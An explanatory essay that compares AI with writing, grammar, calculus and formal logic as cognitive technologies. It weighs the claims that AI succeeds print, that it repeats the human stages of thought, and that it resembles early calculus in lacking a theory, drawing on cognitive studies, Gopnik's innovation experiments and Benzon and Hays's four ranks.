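# Comparing the development of AI with the history of writing, grammar, calculus and formal logic

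## What counts as a cognitive technology, and three ways AI is compared with one

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems for tasks that take thought when people do them, such as translating a letter, writing a program or proving a theorem. People who try to explain what AI is, or where it is heading, often compare it with writing, grammar, calculus and formal logic, older inventions that changed how humans think. They make the comparison in three ways. Some expect AI to change human thought as writing did. Others see the human sequence of inventions repeating within AI's own short history. A third group thinks AI today resembles calculus during the period when it worked but nobody could properly explain why.

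Most of these older inventions are cognitive technologies in a fairly plain sense. A cognitive technology is an invented system of signs or procedures, such as writing, numerals or algebraic notation, that lets people do mental work they would do less well, or not at all, without it.

### Multiplying 347 by 28

Suppose someone has to multiply 347 by 28 in their head. A common way is to split 28 into 20 and 8. Eight times 347 is 2,776, which they have to remember while working out that twenty times 347 is 6,940, and that takes several small steps with a digit to carry. They then have to remember both numbers while adding them to get 9,716. Each step is easy, but it is hard to keep all the numbers in memory.

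On paper, the same person writes one number under the other and works from right to left. Eight sevens are 56, so they write 6 and carry 5. Eight fours are 32, plus 5 is 37, so they write 7 and carry 3. Eight threes are 24, plus 3 is 27. The row for the 2 goes underneath, one place further left, with a zero to fill the gap.

```
     347
   ×  28
   -----
    2776
    6940
   -----
    9716
```

Paper helps with arithmetic partly by storing the numbers. In *Separate roles for executive and phonological components of working memory* (Furst and Hitch, 2000), thirty students added pairs of three-digit numbers, sometimes while repeating the word "the" once a second, which occupies the part of memory people use to silently rehearse words and digits. When the numbers disappeared from the screen after four seconds, the repetition doubled the error rate from 16% to 32%, and more than half the answers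 were wrong when the sum had two carries. When the numbers stayed in view, the repetition made no difference. Multiplying 347 by 28 requires remembering a good deal more than these additions did.

Even when a written problem stays in view, keeping one's place in the procedure takes attention. In another of their experiments, the numbers stayed on the screen, but the students had to alternate between reciting letters and weekdays (D, Friday, E, Saturday) while they added. This time they did add worse, and their recitation suffered more as the number of carries increased.

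Paper also lets people inspect their work. In *On Cognitive Artifacts*, the anthropologist Levinson takes up an observation by Jack Goody, who studied what happens when writing first reaches a society. Goody observed that writing preserves speech, so people can look at it again, count it, reorder it and correct it. Someone who doubts the 9,716 can go back along the rows and find any mistake, whereas someone who did the sum mentally can only do it again.

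The rest comes from the notation. Zhang and Norman (1993), in *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems*, point out that a digit's shape and position carry different information. In 347, the shape of the middle digit gives the quantity, four, and its position gives the unit, tens. Because position is visible on the page, someone multiplying 347 by 28 can forget that the 2 means twenty and start its row one place further left. The work becomes mechanical, consisting of six single-digit products, some carrying and a column addition. The person still has to remember what the digit shapes mean and know the multiplication table. In the ancient Greek system, which used letters, the sign for forty did not resemble the sign for four, so the user had to separate quantity from unit mentally.

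Lengnink and Schlimm (2010), in *Learning and understanding numeral systems*, note that Roman numerals have no limitation in principle for basic arithmetic, so it would be too strong to conclude that place value made multiplication possible. According to Levinson, Roman numerals lacked an easy way to show the working. Romans could calculate on an abacus and write down the result, but the steps left no record. Levinson argues that double-entry bookkeeping, which needs such a record, helped bring in the Arabic digits.

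How much all this is worth depends on the problem. Hickendorff, Van Putten and colleagues (2010), in *Individual differences in strategy use on division problems*, gave 362 Dutch twelve-year-olds a set of long divisions and let them choose between head and paper. On the four hard problems, those who wrote got between 59% and 82% right, and those who worked mentally between 40% and 57%. Children who choose paper may of course be different children, so the researchers then made everyone write on a matching set. Those who had worked mentally gained 16 percentage points on average, according to Hickendorff and Van Putten (2011), in *Complex multiplication and division in Dutch educational assessments*. (The matching set always came second, so a little of that could be practice.)

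On the five easier problems, working on paper gave no consistent advantage. A procedure that saves people thought can also make them miss a shortcut they would otherwise have seen. For example, the quick way to divide 2,475 by 25 is to notice that 2,500 ÷ 25 is 100 and subtract one. On the two problems that invited this trick, children interviewed about their mental work had used it in 95% and 75% of cases, but it appeared in 13% and 7% of the written solutions.

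### Where the definition draws its lines

Many inventions that take thought to make are not cognitive technologies. The philosopher Marcelo Dascal gives the example of the wheel, which remains a transport technology even when it carries someone to a scientific conference, because transport is its main use. Dascal counts purely mental procedures, such as memory techniques and formal methods of reasoning, as cognitive technologies. Levinson's core definition, an external aid to internal computation, is narrower, though Levinson also observes that practised abacus users can end up calculating on an imagined abacus. The definition used here follows Dascal's and includes mental procedures.

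Dascal draws two further distinctions that bear on AI. The first is between constitutive technologies, which people need in order to do a task, and those that only make it easier. Paper makes it easier to multiply 347 by 28, but a proof that depends on a vast computer search may be impossible without the computer. The second is between partial technologies, such as paper, which help a person who still does the work, and integral ones, such as a pocket calculator, which do the whole job. People use AI in both ways, and someone who copies the answer 9,716 from a chatbot may not have done any mental work for the chatbot to improve.

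### Writing, grammar, calculus and formal logic

Writing is a system of visible marks that record language. It appeared in Mesopotamia a little before 3000 BCE, and people in China and Mesoamerica later invented it independently. Grammar here means the explicit statement of a language's rules, which its speakers can follow without being able to state. Pāṇini's grammar of Sanskrit dates from roughly the fifth or fourth century BCE, and Greek scholars were writing grammars by about 100 BCE. Of the four, grammar fits the definition of a cognitive technology least well, because people speak and write well without studying it, but it helps them teach a language and check doubtful sentences.

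Calculus is the mathematics of rates of change, such as how fast a falling stone is moving at one instant, and of totals that build up from ever smaller pieces, such as the area under a curve. Newton and Leibniz developed it independently between the 1660s and the 1680s, but mathematicians gave it rigorous foundations only in the nineteenth century. Formal logic studies which conclusions follow from which premises because of their form, whatever their subject. Aristotle founded it in the fourth century BCE, and Boole (from 1847) and Frege (in 1879) turned it into a system for calculating with symbols.

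### The AI systems in the comparison

Expert systems were programs of the 1970s and 1980s that applied hand-written if-then rules to a narrow field, such as diagnosing blood infections. An expert system for arithmetic would contain the column method because a programmer had typed it in.

Large language models get their abilities from training instead. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, and its developers adjust those numbers until it predicts text well. It handles text in tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a few digits, so 347 may be one token or three depending on the system. Most large language models use the transformer, a network design from 2017 that predicts the next token from the tokens before it, giving some more weight than others. Developers don't program the column method into the model,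 so if it can multiply, it learned how from examples.

A chain of thought is the intermediate steps that a language model writes out before its answer. For the sum above, it might write that 347 × 8 is 2,776, then that 347 × 20 is 6,940. These lines become part of the text from which it predicts what follows. Xie and Alanwar (2026) observe in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that language was already the model's input and output. With a chain of thought, the model also reasons in language.

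In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make the rewarded kind of attempt more likely. Arithmetic suits this well because only the correct answer, here 9,716, earns the reward. For proofs, the reward can come from a proof assistant, a program such as Lean that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. A language model coupled to Lean is one example of a neuro-symbolic system, which joins a neural network with a program that manipulates symbols by explicit rules.

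### Three separate claims

The succession claim is that AI is the next in a series of cognitive technologies that includes writing, print and mathematical notation. Levinson makes this claim in passing, describing the replacement of human teams by AI as "merely the latest step in a long line of experiments with cognitive artifacts".

The recapitulation claim is that AI's development repeats the stages of human cognitive technology in the same order. A proponent might say that language models first produced fluent text, then learned to work things out in writing, and are now arriving at formal proof, much as people went from speech to writing to logic. One such proposal has five stages.

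The missing-theory claim is that AI today is a successful practice without foundations, as calculus was before the nineteenth century. On this view, an engineer who can improve a model by enlarging it, but cannot derive from first principles why that works, is like a mathematician in 1700 who got the right answers using infinitely small quantities.

Any of these claims could be true with the other two false, though people easily shift from one to another. Print succeeded writing without itself going through stages like those from speech to logic. Steam engines ran for about a century before physicists had a theory of heat engines, and they are not a cognitive technology. The claims also need different evidence. An experiment in which people reason better after a year of using chatbots would support succession, but would leave open the order of events inside AI research. A timeline on which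 models mastered written working before formal proof would support recapitulation, but would not show how AI affects its users' minds. A proof of exactly why large networks learn as well as they do would make the missing-theory claim false without changing AI's effect on its users.

The comparisons are partly linked, because someone who believes in recapitulation and thinks AI has now reached its calculus stage will expect the theory to be missing. But a missing theory doesn't show that AI has reached that stage, since a practice can lack a theory without being at a stage in any sequence.

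### How to assess an argument from analogy

All three claims rest on analogy. An argument from analogy uses known similarities between a familiar case, the source, and a less familiar one, the target, to infer a further similarity. The strength of such an argument cannot be judged just by counting the similarities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains why with an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that congruent line segments do. A closer resemblance can even make an argument weaker. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which has been used as an argument for life on Mars. That argument is stronger for the Mars of 3.5 billion years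 ago than for Mars today, even though ancient Mars was warmer and less like Antarctica, because cold makes life less likely.

The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 to set the two cases out in columns. Reading across gives the similarities. Reading down gives the relations within each case, above all what causes what. The missing-theory claim, extended into a prediction, would look like this:

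| Calculus around 1700 | AI today |
|---|---|
| Gives correct results | Gives useful results |
| Users cannot justify the method rigorously | Builders cannot fully explain why training works |
| Mathematicians later supplied foundations | Researchers will supply a theory (inferred) |

Hesse required observable similarities between the columns, causal relations within each column, and no known difference in anything essential to the source. These conditions turned out to be too strict. Mathematical analogies involve no causes, and Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity and correctly predicted that it would share a thirteenth, attraction to metal points, without knowing how any of the twelve was connected to it. One also cannot tell which differences are essential without knowing what the analogy is for.

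Paul Bartha's later version keeps the emphasis on reading down but loosens the rest. It requires a clear connection in the source, causal or otherwise, between the shared features and the feature one wants to infer. It also requires reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, so there can be no critical disanalogy, meaning a known difference that removes something the connection depends on. Applying these requirements still takes judgement. The philosopher John Norton argues that no formal scheme can separate good analogies from bad ones, and that we have to judge each one by the facts of the case. Bartha (2020) agrees that there is no universal scheme. Often a good analogy shows only that an idea deserves investigation, not that it is probably true.

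The shared rows in the table matter less than why calculus acquired foundations. The foundations came later, but the order alone doesn't establish a connection. If they came because mathematicians could trace their difficulties to one suspect notion, the infinitely small quantity, and replace it, then the prediction faces a serious objection, because a trained network consists of billions of numbers that nobody chose one by one. If the foundations came for some other reason, this difference may not weaken the prediction.

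The succession claim requires a connection between writing and changes in how people reason. The literacy thesis is that this connection exists, but if schooling rather than writing caused the changes, much less of the comparison carries over to AI. The recapitulation claim requires each stage to make the next possible. That is plausible for writing and grammar, since scholars can compare sentences far more easily when they are written down. Language models differ critically because developers train them from the start on text that already includes grammars, calculus textbooks and treatises on logic, so a model can be trained on later inventions before it has learned earlier ones. Models might still acquire these skills in the historical order, perhaps because the later ones are harder, but that explanation would differ from the one the human case suggests.

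## The argument that AI is the next technology after writing and print

The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans make the fullest case that AI is the next technology after writing and print, in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025). They think people misunderstand large models (language models and related systems that handle images and video) by treating them as artificial minds, and should instead compare them to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies.

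Their terms differ a little from "cognitive technology". *On Feral Library Card Catalogs* (Shalizi, 2025) defines a cultural technology as one that changes how people pass on what they know. Writing does this and also helps people do mental work. The column method for 347 × 28 mainly helps with mental work, while a library catalogue mainly helps people pass on knowledge. Farrell and colleagues also use the term "social technologies" for things like markets and bureaucracies, which coordinate large numbers of people. So AI could be the successor to print in their sense without making any of its users better at reasoning.

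### Access and compression

The argument starts from the observation that writing, print, film and internet search each let people use information that others had recorded. Around 2000, nearly all of this material became digital, and developers could later train models on it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants and on the workers who rated the model's answers during training. The user sees none of these people, so the exchange feels like a conversation with a single author.

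After training, a model keeps only a statistical summary of all that text. Farrell and colleagues compare this summary with prices and official statistics. A baker who sees the price of flour rise can cut back without knowing whether a harvest failed or a mill burned down. Gross domestic product reduces a whole economy to one number. Both are lossy, so nobody can recover the original detail from them, but they are useful because they leave so much out. Leaving out detail can also do harm. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building.

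Unlike a catalogue, a model can also turn a plain argument into flowery prose or condense a long one. The comparison therefore extends beyond libraries to markets and bureaucracies, which reorganise information as well as storing it.

Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, look more closely at what such summaries leave out and who gains from it. In nineteenth-century Chicago, for example, traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers no longer had to inspect each load. But the owners of the grain elevators, who bought from the farmers, could mix good grain with poor until the mixture barely qualified for the better grade. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how, because the system looked purely technical. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar disputes over AI, which may be even harder to argue about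 because engineers often can't tell which details a model has discarded.

The losses are likely to fall on unusual cases, because developers train a statistical model to do well on average and accept worse results in rare situations. A human official who meets an odd case can use it to understand the policy better, whereas an automated system may confidently apply the boundary it has already learned. If a government uses a language model to summarise thousands of public comments, it will probably get a good account of the common complaints but may miss the one comment about a problem nobody had thought of.

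People also change their behaviour once they know how others will summarise it. Senior Chinese officials have judged provincial administrators partly by economic growth, so the administrators learned to manipulate the figures. If senior officials switch to AI-written reports, Farrell and Shalizi expect administrators to manipulate the documents that the AI reads. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, describe an innocent case of the same feedback. Terence Tao, a mathematician, helped start a project that used AI tools to search the literature on open problems and posted the findings on a website. The tools then relied on the website as an authoritative source, which made it harder to use them to find anything new.

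### Why they deny that models are agents

Farrell and colleagues argued separately that large models are "fundamentally different from intelligent agents", and that scaling, meaning more data and computing power for the same designs, would not change this. An intelligent agent, as they describe it, perceives and acts on a changing world, builds models of that world, revises them as evidence comes in and sets new goals. Humans do all this, and cultural technologies depend on it, because copying is pointless unless somebody produces something worth copying. As evidence that large models are different, they pointed to the models' false statements. A model generates likely text and, in their view, has no conception of true and false.

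They think people see agents in chatbots for much the same reason people talk about what "the market" wants. They accept that an artificial system could in principle be an agent, since human brains manage it, but they judge existing attempts to build one, such as those in robotics, to be very far from human abilities.

Shalizi describes a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of symbols, and a prompt as a way to select what kind of continuation to draw from it. He argues that a model instructed to be an agent produces the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent, but that this doesn't make it one. He compares the fear of runaway AI to having nightmares about library card catalogues. He also borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to a person and dies with them, and intellect, which a community stores up.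 For example, millions of people who could never have invented the alphabet learn to use it. On this view, language models supply stored intellect.

A reader commenting on Farrell's newsletter post about the article (2025) complained that the article offers no evidence for its classification, and asked why markets count as social technologies when steam engines don't. Shalizi's definition resolves part of this, because print changes how people pass on knowledge, whereas a steam engine pumps water. The complaint is stronger when applied to agency. Access and compression are real features of large models, but they don't exclude agency. A child also learns most of what she knows from other people and forgets most of the detail, yet she is still an agent, so the claim that models are different in kind needs separate evidence.

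### Compasses, teapots and blickets

Some of that evidence comes from Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*. They distinguish imitation, which passes on what people already know, from innovation, which produces new knowledge through contact with the world. Imitation can include small inferences from what is known, such as that a taller ladder will reach a higher shelf than a short one does. Yiu and colleagues expected systems trained on text to be good at imitation, including inferences like this, and worse at innovation.

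They tested it with problems in which the usual tool was missing. One task, for example, was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. People associate rulers with compasses, but the teapot works because one can trace around its base. In the imitation questions, participants chose which of the same objects went best with the compass. The participants were 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models. Each model answered every question six times, once for each order of the options.

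| | Imitation: chose the associated object | Innovation: chose the object that works |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Guessing would be right about 33% of the time. Every model did worse on innovation than on imitation. Text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, scored so far below chance on innovation that something must have drawn it to the wrong object, presumably that object's association with the missing tool. Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of existing language may not be enough for this kind of innovation.

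The numbers support a weaker conclusion. *Reasoning about Affordances* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025) points out that GPT-4 was 9.3 percentage points behind the children, who were 10.5 points behind the adults, and nobody concluded that children can't innovate. Scores also rose from 8.9% to 58.9% to 75.9% across the three OpenAI models, which looks more like a closing gap than a fixed difference in kind.

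Gjerde and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems, so that no model could have seen the answers in training, and made them harder by adding a second tempting wrong option. For instance, the best object for driving in a nail without a hammer is a saucepan, not a screwdriver. A hundred British adults averaged about 86%. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, scored 12 to 14 points lower when it had to name an object immediately. When the researchers asked it to assess each object in writing first, it scored 85%, level with the adults. So a model trained largely on what people had written and drawn could do the task, provided it wrote out its assessment first.

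(All these participants chose from a short list, of course. Having to think of the teapot unprompted would be harder, for people as well as models.)

Other experiments test the ability to discover causes. A blicket detector is a machine that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called "blickets", are placed on it. Under an OR rule, any one blicket activates the machine, while an AND rule requires a combination. Four-year-olds who played with the machine worked out which blocks were blickets. Yiu and colleagues described the children's observations to several language models in words, and the models failed to work out the rule. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because the children chose their own tests and the models had to rely on the children's.

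Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), again including Gopnik, removed this handicap in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*. Each participant could test any combination of four objects on a machine, and stopped when ready to name the objects that activated it and the rule. At the start, 32 explanations were possible. AND rules are harder to identify because when a pair sets off the machine, one of the two objects might have been enough, and finding out takes more tests. Adults also did better when they ran their own tests. Under the AND rule, 69% of them identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's tests.

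GPT-5 got everything right in 22 of 24 trials with AND rules and in all 24 with OR rules. Among adults, 34 of 51 succeeded with AND rules and 48 of 51 with OR rules. Other models did much worse, and one DeepSeek model solved only 1 of 24 AND problems. Samiei and colleagues stress that the models searched less efficiently than the best people. But those people were a selected group of six, who needed an average of 8.5 tests to solve the AND problems. GPT-5 needed 10.4 when it succeeded, and successful adults overall needed 11.2.

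GPT-5 may well have been trained on articles about blicket detectors. Yiu and colleagues found that some models cited the group's earlier articles in their answers. Such training would help with strategy, but GPT-5 still had to test the objects to find out which two of the four worked the machine on a particular trial. The experiment didn't include children, so four-year-olds, who often beat adults at AND rules, might do as well as GPT-5 or better.

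Some newer results favour Gopnik's side. *Lomekwi* (2026) distinguishes using a tool from discovering how to make one. In its artificial environments, where models can rely little on what they already know, larger models were often worse at working out that they could build a tool. This suggests that getting better at using familiar tools doesn't guarantee getting better at discovering new ones.

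### Spreading ideas and producing them

Klowden and Tao accept that AI is a successor to writing and print, calling it "a natural evolution of human tools" for creating, organising and spreading ideas, but they still think it breaks with the past. In their account, earlier tools mostly affected secondary parts of intellectual work, such as communicating results. The printing press changed how ideas travelled, but people still had to come up with them. AI can automate large parts of the creative process itself and produce pictures, proofs and theories with far less human supervision.

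As a result, they argue, we can no longer infer much about the thinking behind a work from the work itself. An image generator can produce a pleasing landscape that no particular place inspired, though it was trained on photographs of many real places. A fluent, well-organised proof used to suggest that its author understood the problem, but it is weaker evidence of understanding when it comes from a system trained to produce convincing proofs.

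Their contrast works better for print than for calculus or algebraic notation. A person who applies the rules of calculus to a new curve can find an area nobody knew before, partly because the notation makes the steps mechanical. So some older cognitive technologies did help produce ideas. But a person still chose the curve, carried out the steps and decided how to use the answer. AI can take over more of this work, including, as Klowden and Tao note, much of the prompt writing. In March 2026 they thought deep mathematical conjectures were beyond a fully autonomous AI, but AI systems have since settled several famous ones.

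The economist Tyler Cowen had already raised a version of this objection with Gopnik in October 2025, on the podcast Conversations with Tyler (*Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, 2025). He said her argument overlooked reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought and could by then prove some theorems. Gopnik replied that the web contains patterns of reasoning as well as facts, so a model can pick up the steps people take to solve a maths problem and reproduce them in a new one. She compared such a model to a legal code, which contains more law than any lawyer knows but which nobody would call a lawyer.

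This explains how a model might come to reason, but it doesn't rule out new results. Scientists also learn their methods from other people and discover things by applying them to new cases. The legal code is an odd comparison, because somebody has to read it and apply it to a client's situation, and a reasoning model can now attempt to do that.

Gopnik has said what would change her mind. She told Cowen that she would be impressed by systems that designed experiments and discovered something about the world that nobody around them knew. At a talk reported by the John Templeton Foundation, she asked for a system that could explore the external world by itself and change what it thought as a result. In a study she co-wrote, GPT-5 did a small version of this with the four objects, but in a text-based world with only 32 possible explanations, which is far simpler than the world a two-year-old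 explores.

### The agents of 2026

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running programs, opening files or sending messages, and use the results to determine its next action. RealClearBooks' *AI's Blank Space* (2026) describes OpenClaw, an agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger launched early in 2026. People used it to answer their email, arrange meetings and manage files without supervising it, and some let it write and apply new code. In an essay that Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026) summarised, the health informatics professor Paul Taylor recounts that by May AI had gone from writing snippets of code to developing, testing and maintaining whole software systems by itself.

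An agent repairing a faulty program reads the code, makes a change and runs the tests. If a test fails in a way that nobody predicted, the agent drops its first explanation and tries another. The result of that test is not in any training text. The agent acts, observes what happens and revises its view, which is most of what Farrell and colleagues require of an agent. It is less clear whether the agent sets new goals, since a user normally supplies the overall aim, although the agent works out many smaller aims on the way.

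An agent that keeps editing a program until the tests pass has a goal in at least the sense that a thermostat does when it switches the heating on and off until the room is warm enough. Shalizi wrote that language models lack goals even in this sense. He could say that the test result is only more text in the prompt, and that the model is still sampling a continuation. That may be right about how each step is produced, but it leaves open what the whole system does over many steps.

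Training has changed too. Yiu and colleagues wrote that nothing in the training of large language models was designed to seek the truth, and they contrasted this with reinforcement learning systems that act on the world and learn from what happens. Developers now use reinforcement learning on language models as well, rewarding them for programs that run or proofs that a proof assistant accepts. This rewards the model for being right about some things, not merely for resembling its sources. By Yiu and colleagues' own standard, such a model is closer to seeking the truth than the models of 2023, at least where its answers can be checked.

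The *Science* article's claim that scaling the existing designs would not produce agents can be defended. The agents of 2026 also depend on reinforcement learning and on software that lets them act, and the article allowed for future systems that were more like agents. But this defence doesn't extend to the article's advice to stop debating large models as agents, because developers built agents out of large models within about a year.

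Evans, one of the four, has since co-written a paper that gives them a better reply. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) treats AI systems as actors that argue, divide up work and copy themselves to handle parts of a task, but still places AI in a sequence with language, writing, law and bureaucracy. Evans and his co-authors think each of these brought many minds together into something more capable than its members. A Sumerian scribe who recorded grain didn't understand what the whole accounting system did for the economy, but the system worked anyway. A corporation is also a social technology, even though it consists of agents and can itself act in law. So Evans and his co-authors can accept that AI systems are agents and still count societies of people and AI agents as the next social technology.

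That position is consistent, but it abandons the contrast the original article relied on. It also weakens the comparison with older institutions. Bureaucracies were always made up of people, who could notice when a rule produced absurd results. In a society made up partly of AI agents, noticing such results may fall to systems with the blind spots that Farrell and Shalizi describe.

Several parts of the comparison hold even if models act and make discoveries. Agents still start from the written record, so the job applicant is still drawing on thousands of strangers. Their training still discards detail, mostly about unusual cases, although an agent that can open the original file or run a test can recover some of it. The quarrel over grain grades also remains a useful guide, because it was about who controlled the summary and who could challenge it, and those questions apply whether or not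 an agent produced the summary.

The history of print is a less reliable guide to where new ideas will come from. Print had its great effects through readers, who met more ideas than before and combined them into new ones. AI can also help readers do this, but it can produce new ideas without them. This difference seriously weakens any forecast that assumes people will remain the only source of new ideas. It matters much less for forecasts about misinformation or about who profits from distributing other people's work.

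Responsibility for a text is harder to assign when a language model writes it. In *Beyond Epistemia*, Cabitza and Colombo (2026) also place language models in the history of writing, and argue that one should judge the whole practice in which people prompt a model, check its output and act on it. They say a model can produce text with serious consequences without understanding it or being answerable for it. Farrell and colleagues note that societies tempered the effects of print with editors, peer review and libel law. Those institutions rely on an author or publisher who has to answer for a text. When an AI agent writes and sends a message that its owner never read, somebody has to decide who is answerable for it.

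## Theories that divide the history of human thought into stages

Farrell and his colleagues list AI with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, but they don't claim that any of these had to come before the next. Stage models, by contrast, divide the history of human thought into periods that differ in kind, come in a fixed order and each depend on the one before. The recapitulation claim needs a stage model, because AI can't repeat a sequence that never existed.

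William Benzon, an independent scholar, and the linguist David Hays proposed a stage model that covers computers at length. Hays ran the RAND Corporation's research on machine translation in the 1950s and 1960s. Benzon recounts in *Hays Tradition* that he joined Hays's research group in Buffalo in 1974, while he was a graduate student in English.

### The four ranks

Benzon and Hays (1990), in *The evolution of cognition*, sort cultures into "ranks" by how their people form abstract concepts. Each rank has a general way of thinking, a mechanism that makes it possible and a medium that lets people use the mechanism routinely. Benzon (2017) gives rough dates for the ranks in *Redefining the Coming Singularity*.

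| Rank | Way of thinking | Mechanism | Medium | Began, years ago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Abstraction | Metaphor | Speech | 50,000 |
| 2 | Rationalisation | Metalingual definition | Writing | 5,000 |
| 3 | Theory | Algorithm | Calculation | 500 |
| 4 | Model | Control | Computation | 50 |

People cannot see or touch abstractions such as justice, so they need an indirect way to think about them. Metaphor lets people think about an abstraction in terms of something familiar, as when someone describes a life as a journey.

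Metalingual definition means defining a term in words. Hays's usual example was charity, which he defined as someone doing something nice for someone else without thought of reward. Many different stories fit that pattern. "Reward" is also abstract and needs its own definition, which may contain other abstract words, so the definitions form a network.

An algorithm is a procedure that people can follow step by step without judgement. Benzon and Hays contrast algorithms with definitions in a passage that Benzon quotes in *Botanical classification and the theory of evolution* (2026). Someone exploring a network of definitions stops when it seems coherent, which may be at a different point for another person. But anyone who multiplies 347 by 28 with the column method should get 9,716, and two people who get different answers can find the mistake. Benzon and Hays think checkable procedures prepared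 the way for experimental science, in which different observers test the same theory.

Benzon and Hays also think Europeans needed both the algorithm and machinery before they could picture the whole universe as a machine whose motions one could calculate. Indian mathematicians developed the procedures but took little interest in machines, while northern Europeans had mills and sawmills but, at first, no such mathematics. Benzon and Hays point out that China had clockwork in the eleventh century but never developed the idea of a clockwork universe.

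The fourth mechanism, control, is the explicit ordering of operations in time. Mathematicians had used algorithms for centuries before Alan Turing explained in 1936 what an algorithm is. He imagined a machine that performs one simple action at a time, following a table of rules. He also described a universal machine that could carry out any algorithm, given a description of it. Benzon and Hays associate this rank with building and comparing models, whereas earlier scientists had looked for the one true theory.

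They summarise each move to a higher rank in one sentence: "The new thinker can think about what the old thinker thought with." For example, a clerk calculates with an algorithm, whereas Turing studied algorithms themselves. The idea comes from the psychologist Jean Piaget, who called it reflective abstraction and used it to explain how children's reasoning develops. A culture rises in rank only if the medium lets a few gifted people teach the new way of thinking to a significant number of others.

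### Plants and animals through the ranks

In a 2026 essay, Benzon traces the classification of living things through all four ranks. People in preliterate societies usually have words for tree, vine, bird and fish, but often none for plant or animal. Their grammar still reflects the distinction, since verbs like "run" and "listen" apply to animals but not to plants. Benzon speculates that they classify by appearance. All trees look somewhat alike, but a trout looks no more like a rat than like a pine.

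Writing let people make lists and compare what they said about each kind of creature, which helped them notice the two missing categories. Aristotle then defined plants, animals and humans by their powers. Plants grow and reproduce, animals can also sense and move, and humans can also reason. Later thinkers extended the series up through the angels to God and called it the Great Chain of Being.

From the late fifteenth century, European naturalists began asking whether the plants around them were the ones that ancient authors had described. They also needed a way to find out whether a flower that grew near Florence grew near Paris too, so they developed standard descriptions, accurate drawings and collections of specimens. In 1694 Rudolf Camerarius showed by experiment that plants reproduce sexually, and in 1735 Carl Linnaeus published a system that classified them by their stamens and pistils.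 Benzon puts this work at Rank 3. He puts Darwin at Rank 4 because Darwin explained the classification that Linnaeus had used. Darwin asked why species fit so neatly into genera, and genera into families, and answered that they share ancestors.

The step from Linnaeus to Darwin fits the theory's summary sentence very well, but it gives less support to the theory's claims about mechanisms and media. Sorting creatures by appearance doesn't require metaphor. The passage that assigns Linnaeus to Rank 3, which Benzon quotes from the chatbot Claude, describes him as using metalingual definition, a Rank 2 mechanism, along with careful observation. And Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, long before anyone could have used computation as a routine medium. So the example supports the idea that thinkers build on earlier thought by examining it, but it doesn't show that a new medium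 made each step possible, which is the claim that a comparison between AI and writing depends on.

### Where Benzon puts computers and language models

In 1990 Benzon and Hays compared the computer with the steam locomotive. Before the locomotive, only animals and people had moved by themselves, and people took time to accept that a machine could move itself without deciding where to go. Benzon and Hays thought computers caused a similar confusion, because people had previously used language only with one another. They dismissed as fantasy predictions that computers would inevitably surpass human intelligence, but they expected people to eventually build machines that could do what only humans had done before.

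By 2017 Benzon was using the ranks to argue against superintelligence. Nobody knows how to program superintelligence directly, so a machine would have to construct its own knowledge, and Benzon thought it would have to go through all four ranks in order, as people do in their education. No one learns quantum mechanics straight after primary school. A computer working with Aristotle's physics would not arrive at Newton's just by being extremely fast.

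This is a strong version of the recapitulation claim, because it holds that machines must develop in the same order as humans did. Some ideas may depend on others, since nobody can do quantum mechanics without algebra. But that dependence is between the subjects themselves, and a learner can encounter both at once, as a language model does in training.

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, impressed Benzon, but he didn't think it understood language. It had learned how words relate to one another, but it had no body through which to connect them to things. He wanted developers to add explicit models of the world, like those in older symbolic AI.

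Two years later, Benzon tried out Hays's Rank 2 mechanism on ChatGPT in *Abstract concepts and metalingual definition* (2022). He gave it a story in which a man rescues people from a burning building but the press praises a wealthy executive who did nothing. ChatGPT answered that this was unjust and, when asked, rewrote the story so that the rescuer got the credit. A former student of Hays asked it whether a gift still counts as charity if the recipient gives something in return. ChatGPT said that this depended on what the giver expected, and that a thank-you made no difference. Benzon concluded that it had a "pretty decent command" of the concept. These few conversations show that ChatGPT is competent with definitions, but not whether it acquired that competence after learning to use metaphor, as Hays's ranks would require.

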